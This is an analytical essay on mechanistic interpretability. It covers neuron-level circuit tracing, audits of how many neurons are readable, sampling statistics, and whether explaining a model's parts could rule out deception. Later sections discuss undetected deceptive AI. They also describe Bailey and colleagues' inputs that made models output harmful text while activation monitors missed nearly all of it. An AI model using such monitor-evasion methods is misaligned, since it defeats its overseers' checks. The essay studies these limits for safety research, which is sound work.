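### Tracing the model's own neurons

Error nodes exist because a transcoder is a separate network that makes mistakes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoided error nodes by tracing circuits through Llama 3.1 8B's own neurons.

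Researchers had generally assumed that neurons would give large, unreadable circuits. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage, because many used the output of an MLP layer, in which the neurons' contributions are already mixed, rather than the activations of individual neurons. Circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. Ameisen and colleagues had also found their transcoders better than neurons, but only after setting weakly active neurons to zero, which Arora and colleagues object is not the same as tracing the neurons as they are.

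Their main test used sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", which the model should continue with "have" rather than "has". They estimated each neuron's effect on this choice, kept the neurons with the largest effects, and set the rest to their average values. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and setting only those 200 to their averages removed nearly all of it. This circuit is as compact as one made of autoencoder features. However, the test is narrow, since the model only chooses between two verb forms in templated sentences, and the result identifies the neurons without explaining what they do.

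Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas experiment. Their program selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activity of any group except "state" altered the model's top prediction. When the team suppressed the "Texas" neurons, for example, the model named the capitals of other states. On most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

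The agreement is strong evidence for the Texas step, because the two teams used different models and different units of analysis. But 234 of the 257 neurons play no part in the explanation. Arora and colleagues' method removes the reconstruction error but leaves more parts to describe, and they concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

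The same team tried to automate that description in *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Their program groups neurons that respond to the same parts of the prompt and promote the same outputs. One language model then writes a description of each group, and another uses the description to predict how strongly each input token drives the group, or how much the group promotes each possible output. On the questions about capitals, the predictions for inputs had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true values, compared with 0.78 when people wrote the descriptions. For outputs, the correlation was 0.81 with the language model's descriptions and 0.65 with people's. Automation therefore seems to lose little accuracy here. But a correlation of 0.77 accounts for only about 60% of the variation, so both the automated and the human descriptions are still approximate.

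Approximate descriptions can mislead. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of informal results, describes two transcoder features that were active when a model had to name the colour of grass. Both responded to text about green and promoted words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other did not change it. This second feature was connected to features for the numerical codes that represent colours on web pages. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing it changed the answer to the code for blue.

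The researchers then gave an AI model ten groups of similar-looking features and asked it to pick the one in each group that would change a particular answer. A perfect ranking would score 0 and guessing would score 0.5. With the usual descriptions, the model scored 0.446, barely better than guessing. When the researchers added information about which later features each one connects to, the score improved to 0.355. Ten groups are a small sample, and the researchers chose features that were hard to tell apart. Even so, a researcher who labels a feature "green" from its examples may know very little about what the feature does.

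### Which gaps are closing

If the opacity of these models is relative, the unexplained part should shrink as tools improve, and it has shrunk somewhat. Reconstruction error fell in both the 18-layer model and Haiku as Ameisen and colleagues added features, although each increase improved the graphs' scores by less than the one before. Computing time is not yet much of an obstacle. They estimate that a transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip, and that one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours. That is 18 times as long for a model four and a half times the size, but still little computing for a company that trains large models.

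Larger transcoders made other problems worse. In Haiku, they left less error, but their features for saying "during" were narrower, so the researchers had more features to group. In the 18-layer model, larger transcoders were slightly worse at predicting the direction of the model's responses to a change, and clearly worse at predicting their size. Adding features alone will therefore not produce a complete explanation.

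Attention is a better example of progress, since within months a new method explained what the first graphs could not. But the solutions for attention and error nodes remain separate. Although Arora and colleagues' circuit for Dallas has no error nodes, both of their methods hold attention fixed, so the circuit does not explain why heads moved information from one word to another. Kamath and colleagues explain attention, but error nodes still interrupt their graphs. For inactive features, Ameisen and colleagues suggested only a few ideas beyond comparing pairs of prompts, such as searching for features that become active when one other feature is switched off.

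The results so far are compatible with a permanent trade-off, in which an explanation of a large model can be short or accurate but not both. They are weak evidence for it, though, because they come from less than two years of work with a handful of methods. The study of line breaks in Haiku offers a small-scale counterexample, where replacing ten features with a single curve made the description both shorter and more informative. But Gurnee and colleagues found the curve by hand, for a task in which they could measure every quantity that mattered.

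## Chosen examples and random samples

Line-breaking is easier to measure than most of a language model's abilities, so Gurnee and colleagues may have explained a case that is unusual as well as convenient. Premise 4 is that the solved cases are a fair sample of what networks contain, and whether that is true depends on how researchers chose those cases.

### How a case comes to be studied

Researchers often choose a task they already understand, such as clock arithmetic, shuffling or Othello, so that they can recognise a correct procedure. Nobody can describe how to judge whether an argument is sound as fully as they can describe these tasks. How a network performs a task with a short, known algorithm can probably also be explained more briefly than most of what a language model does.

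Researchers also select cases after seeing how well a method works on them. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits to interpret by hand because those circuits looked simple, and Lindsey and colleagues wrote mainly about prompts where they had learned something from their attribution graphs. Selecting by result gives a more misleading view of a model than selecting by task. If a method works only on simple mechanisms, all its successes will involve simple mechanisms, however complicated the rest of the model is.

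A team that spends three months on a behaviour and cannot explain it has little to publish, which narrows the choice of examples further. Journalists then pick the best of the published ones. When Anthropic released its two papers on attribution graphs, TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* led with the rabbit couplet.

In their survey *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) accused interpretability researchers of cherry-picking, or presenting a method's best results as if they were typical. Stephen Casper, a co-author, repeated the complaint in his blog series *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023).

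Optimists can reply that an existence proof doesn't need a fair sample. If somebody claims that a mountain is impossible to climb, one person who climbs it refutes the claim, however unusual she is. An existence proof is enough for premises 1 and 2, but it doesn't support a conclusion about frontier systems, just as one person's climb is little evidence of how many people could reach the summit.

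A list of successes says very little about the success rate unless we know how many attempts there were. Suppose a method works on a proportion *r* of cases and researchers try it on *N* of them, chosen independently. The chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-r)^N$$

If a method works 5% of the time, fifty attempts have a 92% chance of producing at least one success, which is practically certain if the method works 90% of the time. A paper with one beautiful example is therefore almost as likely to appear if the method nearly always fails as if it nearly always works.

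### Success rates with a denominator

Lindsey and colleagues are unusually candid about their failures, reporting that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It is hard to generalise from that rate because they chose the prompts themselves, presumably expecting to learn something. The rate might be lower for a random sample of what people type into a chatbot. "Satisfying insight" is also a much weaker standard than a complete explanation. But some of the failures came from problems that researchers have since reduced. Kamath and colleagues, for example, later explained part of how Haiku answers the question about World War II.

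The rabbit couplet is also one of several poems the team examined, and they found features for planned words in only about half of them. Like most success rates in interpretability, this one is ambiguous, because when a method finds nothing, the mechanism may be unreadable, the method may have missed it, or it may not exist.

Some studies of toy networks avoid choosing examples by training many copies of a network from random starting weights. Yip and colleagues found that every neuron kept the same main frequency in 100 of their 151 modular addition networks, and Wu and colleagues could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45 of their 100 shuffling networks. Each set is a fair sample of networks trained in one way on one task, but a good explanation did not fit every network in either set.

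To estimate how much of a language model people can understand, researchers need something they can list and sample. They can use its neurons, drawing some at random or examining every one, but not its mechanisms, because nobody knows how many there are or where one ends and another begins.

### Labelling every neuron in GPT-2 XL

OpenAI researchers attempted a complete survey in 2023. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, studied GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. It has 48 layers with 6,400 MLP neurons each, 307,200 in total, far too many for people to examine by hand. The team therefore used GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to do it:

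1. GPT-4 received passages on which a neuron was highly active, together with its activation at each token, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. GPT-4 then received only the description and predicted the neuron's activation at each token of some text.
3. The team compared the predictions with the real activations. The score was close to 1 if they rose and fell together and close to 0 if the predictions were no better than guesses.

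The project found about 1.7% of neurons (roughly 5,200) interpretable "by our most generous measure", as Cammarata later put it. A neuron counted as interpretable if its description scored above 0.7, which means the description accounted for at least about half of the variation in the neuron's activity.

The yield may have been this low because the neurons were too jumbled to describe, or because GPT-4 wrote poor descriptions, although descriptions by human contractors also scored poorly. The score measures how well a description predicts the strength of a neuron's response to each token, so a description can be right about what the neuron responds to and still score poorly.

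Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, from the same year, reported even worse results. A human rater scored neurons from a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

Results like these persuaded many researchers to study learned features instead of neurons. The features looked much cleaner at first, but Astral Codex Ten recounts that an apparent "God" feature could also be active on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or even on text with no logical connection to God. Researchers had judged features partly by their best examples, a mistake they could also make with neurons.

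### The neuron for cats and cars

Nick Cammarata, who had started OpenAI's labelling project, changed his mind about neurons after moving to Goodfire, an interpretability company. On 15 October 2026 he published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long essay that he calls informal and a working hypothesis. He argues that researchers misread the classic evidence of polysemantic neurons, and that they can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

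His best-known example is the neuron from *Zoom In* that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. He co-wrote that paper and had looked at the neuron's images hundreds of times before he asked what single thing they might show. He decided it was a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a bullet train's nose and a pool table's corner also activate the neuron, while round shapes inhibit it. The Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron does not fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

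Any two pictures have something in common, so the resemblance between cats and cars is weak evidence by itself. The other images are better evidence, because someone who thought the neuron detected cats and cars would have had no reason to expect a response to a pool table. A complete account would also have to explain the cat legs.

Head Topics reports that a revision on 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. The new description is therefore closer to the old one than it first seemed. A pure shape detector would respond to any V, so if this neuron responds more strongly to the Vs on cats and cars, its label has to mention cats and cars.

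Cammarata also reconsiders the circuit that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition. A car feature seemed to be spread across unrelated dog neurons, and later neurons were supposed to recover it. He now says no later neurons read that combination. He adds that this was the only such circuit he ever saw and that, as far as he knows, nobody has published another. So the pessimists may also have relied on a chosen example. If he is right, an unrepresentative case helped persuade much of the field to stop studying neurons directly.

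*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) provides further evidence for superposition in the same network. It applied sparse autoencoders to the network and split some of its polysemantic neurons into cleaner features. This evidence is not conclusive, because an autoencoder with enough features could also split a genuine V detector into one feature for the Vs of cats and another for the Vs of cars.

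Cammarata blames the network's design for most of the confusion. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. When he retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to the architecture, he found 99% to 100% of them easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that they were all broadly readable. Smaller versions had more general neurons, such as one for all cars, while larger versions had separate neurons for different kinds of car.

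If other researchers confirm this, it is good news for interpretability, but it also means that a success rate measured on one architecture may be a poor guide to another. A design change that was not intended to affect readability made an almost unreadable layer almost fully readable.

### Related meanings and arbitrary ones

Many neurons in language models still respond to several things, and Cammarata attributes most of these cases to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires new meanings during training related to its existing ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call the combination arbitrary.

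Under superposition, by contrast, the meanings that share a neuron are unrelated. This matters for the optimist's case because understanding one meaning helps a researcher find the others only if they are related. The researcher has to discover unrelated meanings separately, and knowing most of them gives no clue to the rest.

In another of Cammarata's examples, quoted by the newsletter thezvi, a neuron in a frontier language model responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali text and to web addresses encoded in Base64, a scheme that turns data into strings of letters and digits. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the addresses, they contained "pr" words too.

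These examples are persuasive individually, but Cammarata chose them. The hypothesis is also hard to refute, because a long enough series of small steps can connect almost any two ideas. A stricter test would be to train the same network many times from different starting weights. According to Cammarata's description of superposition, a network could combine its concepts in many almost equally good ways, so the pairs that share a neuron should differ between runs. If the same pairs recurred more often than expected by chance, they would probably be related in a way that matters to the network's computation, even if a person couldn't see the relation.

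### Seventy per cent of five hundred neurons

Cammarata also took random samples, which are more useful for premise 4 than any single neuron. The Hindustan Times reports that he returned to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools, drew 500 of its neurons at random, and judged that about 70% of them have one main meaning.

A random sample of 500 is large enough to give a fairly precise estimate. The usual 95% margin of error is

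$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{500}} \approx 0.04$$

or about 4 percentage points. If Cammarata had judged all 307,200 neurons in the same way, he would probably have found one main meaning in between 66% and 74% of them. The margin is wider for any smaller part of the network. Five hundred neurons amount to only about ten per layer, too few to show whether some layers are much more readable than others.

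The calculation allows for luck in which neurons he drew, but not for disagreement about what counts as "one main meaning". If a stricter judge examined the same 500 neurons and decided that 100 of the 350 successes had two meanings, the estimate would fall to 50%, far outside the margin. Sampling 50,000 neurons would shrink the margin to 0.4 points, but the two judges' estimates would still differ by about 20 points.

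Whether a neuron counts as having one meaning can depend on the standard used to judge it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, that is active both on a prompt about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. A judge who looked only at the inputs would say that the neuron has two unrelated meanings, but it promotes the word "John" on both prompts, which a judge who looked at its effects would count as one meaning.

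For his other main audit, Cammarata used Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model, and counted "poles" instead of neurons. In most recent language models, a neuron's activation is the product of two quantities calculated from the residual stream *x*:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x)$$

Here *g* and *u* are lists of weights, and SiLU, a smoother version of ReLU, mostly blocks negative values. The second factor can have either sign, so the neuron can be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others, and each sign is called a pole. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and about 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

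Counting poles gives a higher figure than counting neurons would. If 90% of poles have one job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one job at each pole (0.9 × 0.9), and many of those have two different jobs, one at each pole. The 90% for Qwen3-32B and the 70% for GPT-2 XL are therefore not directly comparable, though there may be good reasons to treat poles separately, since the two signs push the output in opposite directions.

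### How loose is "one main job"?

Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's standard is too loose. Several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

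Some of Cammarata's own descriptions show why. He describes one neuron as tracking "a sense of righteousness" about a cheap purchase that has outperformed a more expensive one. That may be exactly what the neuron responds to. But if descriptions can be this long and specific, it is easier to fit one to almost any set of examples, and saying that a neuron has "one job" means less. A fair standard would have to limit the description's length or require it to predict the neuron's activity on new text.

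Neurons also appear to respond to more things when weak activations are included. When Cammarata includes them, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds to people associated with him and to MAGA hats, and a neuron for the *Titanic* responds to other voyages and to steam engines. One of his tools reported that the *Titanic* neuron also had unrelated functions. He found that in many of those cases the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the tool had missed because it looked only at earlier text. Whether detecting the *Titanic* and detecting that the next word is "boat" count as one function or two is a matter of judgement.

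Cammarata concedes much of this in a footnote. He says that the share of neurons with a single function depends on the threshold for weak activations, on depth and on what one views as "one thing", and that he included a number because early readers felt lost without one. In sets he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations, though he warns that these samples were relatively small. He thinks that little in interpretability depends on the exact figure and that the reason several things share a neuron matters much more.

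That seems reasonable for someone deciding how to study a network, because a neuron with three related meanings is usable if a researcher can learn all three. But Premise 4 is a claim about how common readable parts are, so an optimist who relies on it cannot treat the rate as unimportant. Whether a neuron is "not an arbitrary mixture" is also a matter of judgement, because someone has to decide which meanings are related.

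### From 1.7% to 90%

Many readers took the essay to show that the readable share of neurons had risen from 1.7% to 90%. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that it "may be remembered as a major moment in scientific history". The newsletter thezvi, which is broadly favourable to the work, objects that nobody has shown a like-for-like increase of this size. The audits differ in what they counted and in what they accepted as success:

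| Audit | What it counted | Standard | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023, GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | A description predicts activity with a score above 0.7 | 1.7% |
| Cammarata, 2026, GPT-2 XL | 500 random neurons | One main meaning | about 70% |
| Cammarata, 2026, Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | One main job | about 90% |

The two audits of GPT-2 XL are the most comparable because the network did not change between them, so the whole difference in results must come from better tools and a different standard. To tell how much each contributed, researchers would have to apply one standard to both sets of descriptions. For example, they could have a model predict the 500 neurons' activity from the new descriptions and calculate the 2023 score. If about 70% passed, this would be a dramatic case of relative opacity, similar to the discovery of "mine" and "yours" in Othello-GPT. If only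 5% passed, most of the apparent progress would be due to the change of standard.

Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, put the understood share of leading models at less than 0.01%. That figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right because they measure different things. Cammarata counted neurons whose function he could name, while Hilton was talking about a model's inner workings, which include how neurons interact and how attention routes information between positions. Someone could name every neuron's function without knowing how the neurons work together to produce the model's output.

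Nanda's related point about completeness is that, as the Hindustan Times puts it, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. The example is deliberately silly, but the audits do not measure such combined effects because they consider neurons one at a time. Cammarata replies that understanding accumulates as in a jigsaw, with each explained neuron limiting what its neighbours can be doing. He therefore thinks explaining a whole network may be easier than explaining only the parts that matter most for safety. He calls the hope that this might be most of what interpretability needs "highly speculative". Chris Potts of Stanford University dismissed the essay as little more than a hunch.

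Goodfire has a commercial interest in the outcome. IBTimes UK reports that the company was worth $1.25 billion in February 2026, and Goodfire's *intentional design* describes its work on technology for steering how models learn during training, which is easier to sell if customers believe that networks are readable. But Cammarata was arguing against a view that his own earlier papers had made popular, which people don't often do for personal gain. We can't tell from either consideration whether he judged the 500 neurons correctly, so somebody else has to examine them.

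### The technical paper

The more technical companion paper promised in the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on Goodfire's own website on 10 November 2026. It examines the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its MLP neurons into groups called experts and uses only a few groups for each token.

They accept that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on what one regards as a single concept. To reduce this problem, they traced which earlier parts of the network drive each neuron and how later parts use its output. They then grouped each neuron's activity into modes based on these connections, not only on whether the texts that activate it seem similar. They report that a majority of neurons have either one mode or one that is overwhelmingly more important than the rest, but that some are "genuinely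 polysemantic". This is a more careful claim than the essay's 90%, although a majority could be that large.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues also tested their descriptions by prediction, which answers part of Nanda's objection. Given only a description, an AI judge could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is less demanding than it sounds, because a random passage seldom has anything to do with Colorado and is easy to tell from one that activates a Colorado neuron. It would be harder to tell passages about Colorado from passages about Utah, or mentions of the state from mentions of the river.

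Accuracy on such a test can also overstate how well a description would work on ordinary text. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of every thousand, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when the neuron fires and when it does not. Out of 100,000 ordinary passages, the judge would correctly pick 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron but wrongly pick about 5,000 others, so fewer than one in fifty of its picks would be right.

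Simulation is a harder test because it requires a prediction for every token. The team switched off a neuron, measured the damage to the model's predictions, and then replaced the neuron's real activity with activity simulated from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that could be undone, though the figure applies only to high activations. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues argue that neurons have most of their influence when their activity is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. They also used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token corpus, which would be difficult if the descriptions were badly wrong.

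To support their focus on strong activations, they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the model's experts to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2 nats per token, a 2.9% increase would lower the probability it typically gives to the right token by about 6%. That is a small drop given how much activity was removed, but an account that ignores weak activations will still leave out some of what the model does.

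### Other models and other texts

The result about weak activations comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, repeats the test on 23 open models, measuring the share of its neurons each model has to keep for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Goodfire's model needed 320 of the 4,096 neurons (7.8%) in the experts it had chosen for a token, and Goodfire had left an additional, always-active expert untouched. In Gemma 3, a family of models that use all their neurons for every token, the smallest model needed 37.9% and the largest 21.5%.

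As models grew, they needed a smaller share of their neurons per token but a larger number, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. For someone who hopes to read a frontier system, this means that more of the activity can be ignored, but there are also more neurons to explain for every token. The results do not contradict Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one main job, because a model can use many neurons at once even if each has a single meaning. But they show that Goodfire's figure of 7.8% is not typical of language models.

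Shone and Dunlap, who are at Anthropic, provide some support for Cammarata from outside Goodfire. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream *at once* in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a different measure again, because a neuron that rarely adds two concepts at once can still have several unrelated meanings on different occasions. The result makes it less likely that single contributions are uninterpretable mixtures, but it does not show how many neurons have only one meaning.

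Shone and Dunlap's second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tested whether neurons are useful for finding harmful text. Neurons chosen for this purpose generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This kind of test has the advantage that success does not depend on anyone's opinion about what counts as one meaning.

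All these audits also sample text, and even when the neurons are chosen at random, the text may not represent everything that activates them. Shone and Dunlap cite earlier work in which explanations of neurons changed with the dataset. Goodfire's paper includes a Colorado neuron that has a rare second mode for tornadoes. If such a mode appeared in one passage per million, a researcher who examined 100,000 random passages would have a 90% chance of missing it and concluding that the neuron had only one function. Such rare modes may matter most on the unusual text that people write to disguise harmful requests. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) likewise treats the range of prompts as central to how hard a model is to interpret.

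Outsiders can check audits of open models because anyone can draw a random sample of their neurons. Cammarata reports similar results for models as large as Kimi K3, an open model with trillions of parameters, so size alone may not be an obstacle. But testingthewaters points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the techniques work on models with undisclosed architectures. In Cammarata's own experiments, changing the architecture was enough to make unreadable neurons readable. Only the companies that own models with undisclosed architectures can draw the sample that premise 4 needs.

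## From understood parts to an understood system

Even a complete and fair survey of a model's parts would not settle what the parts do together. Premise 5 is that understood parts add up to an understood system, and how much this requires depends on what the understanding is for. Researchers may want to explain one output, such as Haiku's answer "Austin" to the question about Dallas, or one ability, such as breaking lines in text of any width. They may instead want to rule out an unwanted behaviour anywhere in the system, for example by showing that a model will never deceive its users.

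### Ruling out a behaviour

To explain an output or an ability, researchers describe something they have found. To rule out a behaviour, they have to show that there is nothing left to find. If $X$ is the set of inputs a system could receive, and $B(x)$ means that it behaves in the unwanted way on input *x*, they must establish that

$$\neg\,\exists x \in X \;\; B(x)$$

Someone who only wants to know about Dallas can ignore an unexplained tenth of the model if it has no influence on that answer. An auditor looking for deception cannot, because the mechanism for it may be in that tenth. Suppose there is a probability *p* that a model contains a harmful mechanism, which is equally likely to be in any part. Suppose also that auditors always recognise it if it is in a part they can explain. If they have explained a fraction *c* of the model and found nothing, the probability that it contains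 the mechanism is still

$$\frac{p\,(1-c)}{1-pc}$$

If the probability starts at 10%, explaining half of the model lowers it only to 5.3%. Explaining 90% lowers it to 1.1%, and explaining 99% to about 0.1%.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. The features found would then be about 3% of the total, which in this calculation lowers the probability from 10% to 9.7%. They may account for much more than 3% of the model's activity, since common features are presumably easier to find. But a rarely active mechanism would then be more likely to be among the features not yet found.

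The calculation is also too optimistic, because it assumes that a harmful mechanism is in one place. The mechanism could instead be a combination of parts, each of which an auditor would label harmless, as in Nanda's example of the neurons for pointed objects and socks. Thirty million features form about 450 trillion pairs, not counting larger groups. Most pairs never interact, but the auditor would have to know which ones do.

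One way to rule something out without explaining everything is to prove a limit on what the unexplained part can do. Wu and colleagues' proofs did this for about half of their shuffling networks, but nobody has a comparable proof for a large language model.

### Descriptions short enough to use

In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that attempts to reverse-engineer large models will probably fail. Their main argument has four premises:

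1. Large AI models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts affect one another weakly and produce behaviour that a few such parts would not.
2. Scientists do not explain complex systems from the smallest parts up. Meteorologists, for example, do not follow every molecule in the atmosphere.
3. People need an explanation short enough to work with, but the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes.
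4. A shortened explanation leaves out rare cases, which no simple rule covers and in which systems often do harm.

The weather comparison is an argument against explaining a model weight by weight, which hardly anyone attempts. Gurnee and colleagues explained a model's line breaks in terms of curves and rotations, much as a meteorologist uses pressure and temperature. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves favour representation engineering, which studies and adjusts patterns of activity across many neurons. These patterns are fairly similar to the features in an attribution graph, although researchers use the graph to trace how one pattern produces the next.

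The premise about length is more serious. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could reduce terabytes of weights to a paragraph of less than a kilobyte. If it were possible, they add, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. For modular addition, they could have, since one line of code computes what the network computes with 227,000 weights. Nobody should expect the same of a language model. But an explanation can be much longer than a paragraph and still count as knowledge. No doctor has read all the literature on human physiology, yet specialists collectively know what it contains.

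Some of a model's size must also come from facts it has stored. A telephone directory is hard to shorten but easy to understand, because every entry works the same way. Nobody has measured how much of a language model resembles a directory and how much consists of procedures with nothing in common. If large models are mostly collections of unrelated special cases, as Othello-GPT may be, Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that no manageable explanation would cover them.

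Their point about rare cases matters most to someone who wants to rule out a behaviour. But a short explanation can help people find exceptions, as Gurnee and colleagues' account of character counting helped them find the "@@" error.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite disappointing results from the field. In a 2021 study of the language model BERT, a neuron seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but with a different dataset it responded most strongly to other kinds. A 2020 paper examined saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly matter most to a model's decision. The maps barely changed when the researchers randomized layers of the model, so the maps cannot have reflected much of what the model had learned. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns on interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent".

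They wrote this two months after Anthropic published its attribution graphs but do not discuss them. Their verdict is also largely about practical benefits, and a discovery can make a network less opaque without being useful. But they raise a deeper doubt by calling it an assumption that AI reasoning consists of processes people can grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend that assumption, which they call the Explanatory View Hypothesis. The solved cases confirm it for particular mechanisms, but whether it holds for whole models remains open.

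### Proving a negative

Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, rejects his earlier view that only interpretability can show whether a sufficiently capable AI is honest. The argument was that a deceptive AI could tell its testers whatever they wanted to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal processing. Nanda replies that interpretability cannot meet the standard of reliability this argument sets for outside tests. Its tools make errors, and superposition makes features hard to separate. If researchers find no mechanism for deception, they may have missed it. He asks whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model to rule out deception.

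To get around this problem, one reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception hidden there. Another reader objected that existing explanations capture perhaps 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models they address. Nanda added that even at 99.9%, the understood part could contain things nobody had noticed, because the exact strength of each activation can carry information that a feature's label leaves out. That part might also consist of a very long list of rules of thumb, each of which makes sense, and he does not know what might emerge when many of them combine. This directly challenges premise 5, because it accepts that each part is understood but denies that this understanding extends to the whole.

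Another reader argued for a lower standard, in which developers only need to know whether deception is common and rising across model generations, or rare and falling. Researchers could estimate that from a sample, without finding every mechanism. But they would have to know that their tools detect about the same share of deception in each generation. If deception were harder to detect in newer models, the measured rate could fall while the true rate rose.

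Bailey and colleagues (2024) showed that such tools can fail badly when someone tries to evade them. They tested several kinds of monitor that look for harmful content in a model's activations, including probes and sparse autoencoders. They then searched for inputs that made the model produce harmful text while its activations looked harmless. These inputs produced harmful text more than 90% of the time, and the monitors missed nearly all of it. When they retrained a monitor on the attacks it had missed, they could find new ones that got past it, and they repeated this more than 70 times.

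McGrath and colleagues (2023) found a different kind of flexibility in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. Some layers contributed strongly to its answers to factual questions, but removing one did much less damage than its contribution suggested. Other layers compensated and typically restored about 70% of the original output.

These results support a narrower conclusion than the one drawn by critics of what they call the causal-mechanistic paradigm, who argue that a network can produce the same behaviour in so many ways that dividing it into causal parts will not make it predictable. Bailey and colleagues defeated monitors that recognise patterns, which can be done without knowing how the model turns those patterns into text. An account of how the model produces harmful text would also have to cover the disguised route, because some computation in the model still produces the text.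 Backup components make circuits larger and harder to test, but Wang and colleagues found and described several of them in GPT-2 small. Still, both studies show that an explanation based on ordinary inputs may not cover everything a network can do, so it cannot rule out a behaviour.

Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports his view that the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead". Nanda limits his pessimism to what human researchers can achieve without a major breakthrough, and says he cannot predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover. His view is a forecast about research, and it doesn't imply that human nature makes the knowledge impossible.

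### The example of biology

Biologists also study systems that nobody designed and that contain more parts than anyone can follow. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), therefore recommend the strategies of the life sciences. Researchers break a behaviour into simpler functions, find the part that carries out each one, and put the parts back together to see whether they produce the behaviour. The aim is to learn how a system's parts work together (its functional organisation), not merely which input features influenced a particular decision.

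Their main example is a study, which Cammarata worked on at OpenAI, of how the image classifier InceptionV1 detects curves. The circuit that detects them has about 50,000 parameters, but the researchers could describe it in a few sentences. Early filters detect short edges, later neurons combine these into lines and slight curves, and the final neurons combine those into full curves. One of the researchers then followed this description to set the weights of an artificial version by hand. The two versions responded very similarly to the same images.

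This is a good small-scale test of premise 5, because the researchers showed that the parts they had described were enough to produce the behaviour, which a list of correct labels could not show. But the circuit is only about 1% of the network, which has between 5 and 6 million parameters according to Rabiza (2026) in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*. Nobody has rebuilt the whole classifier in this way, let alone a language model.

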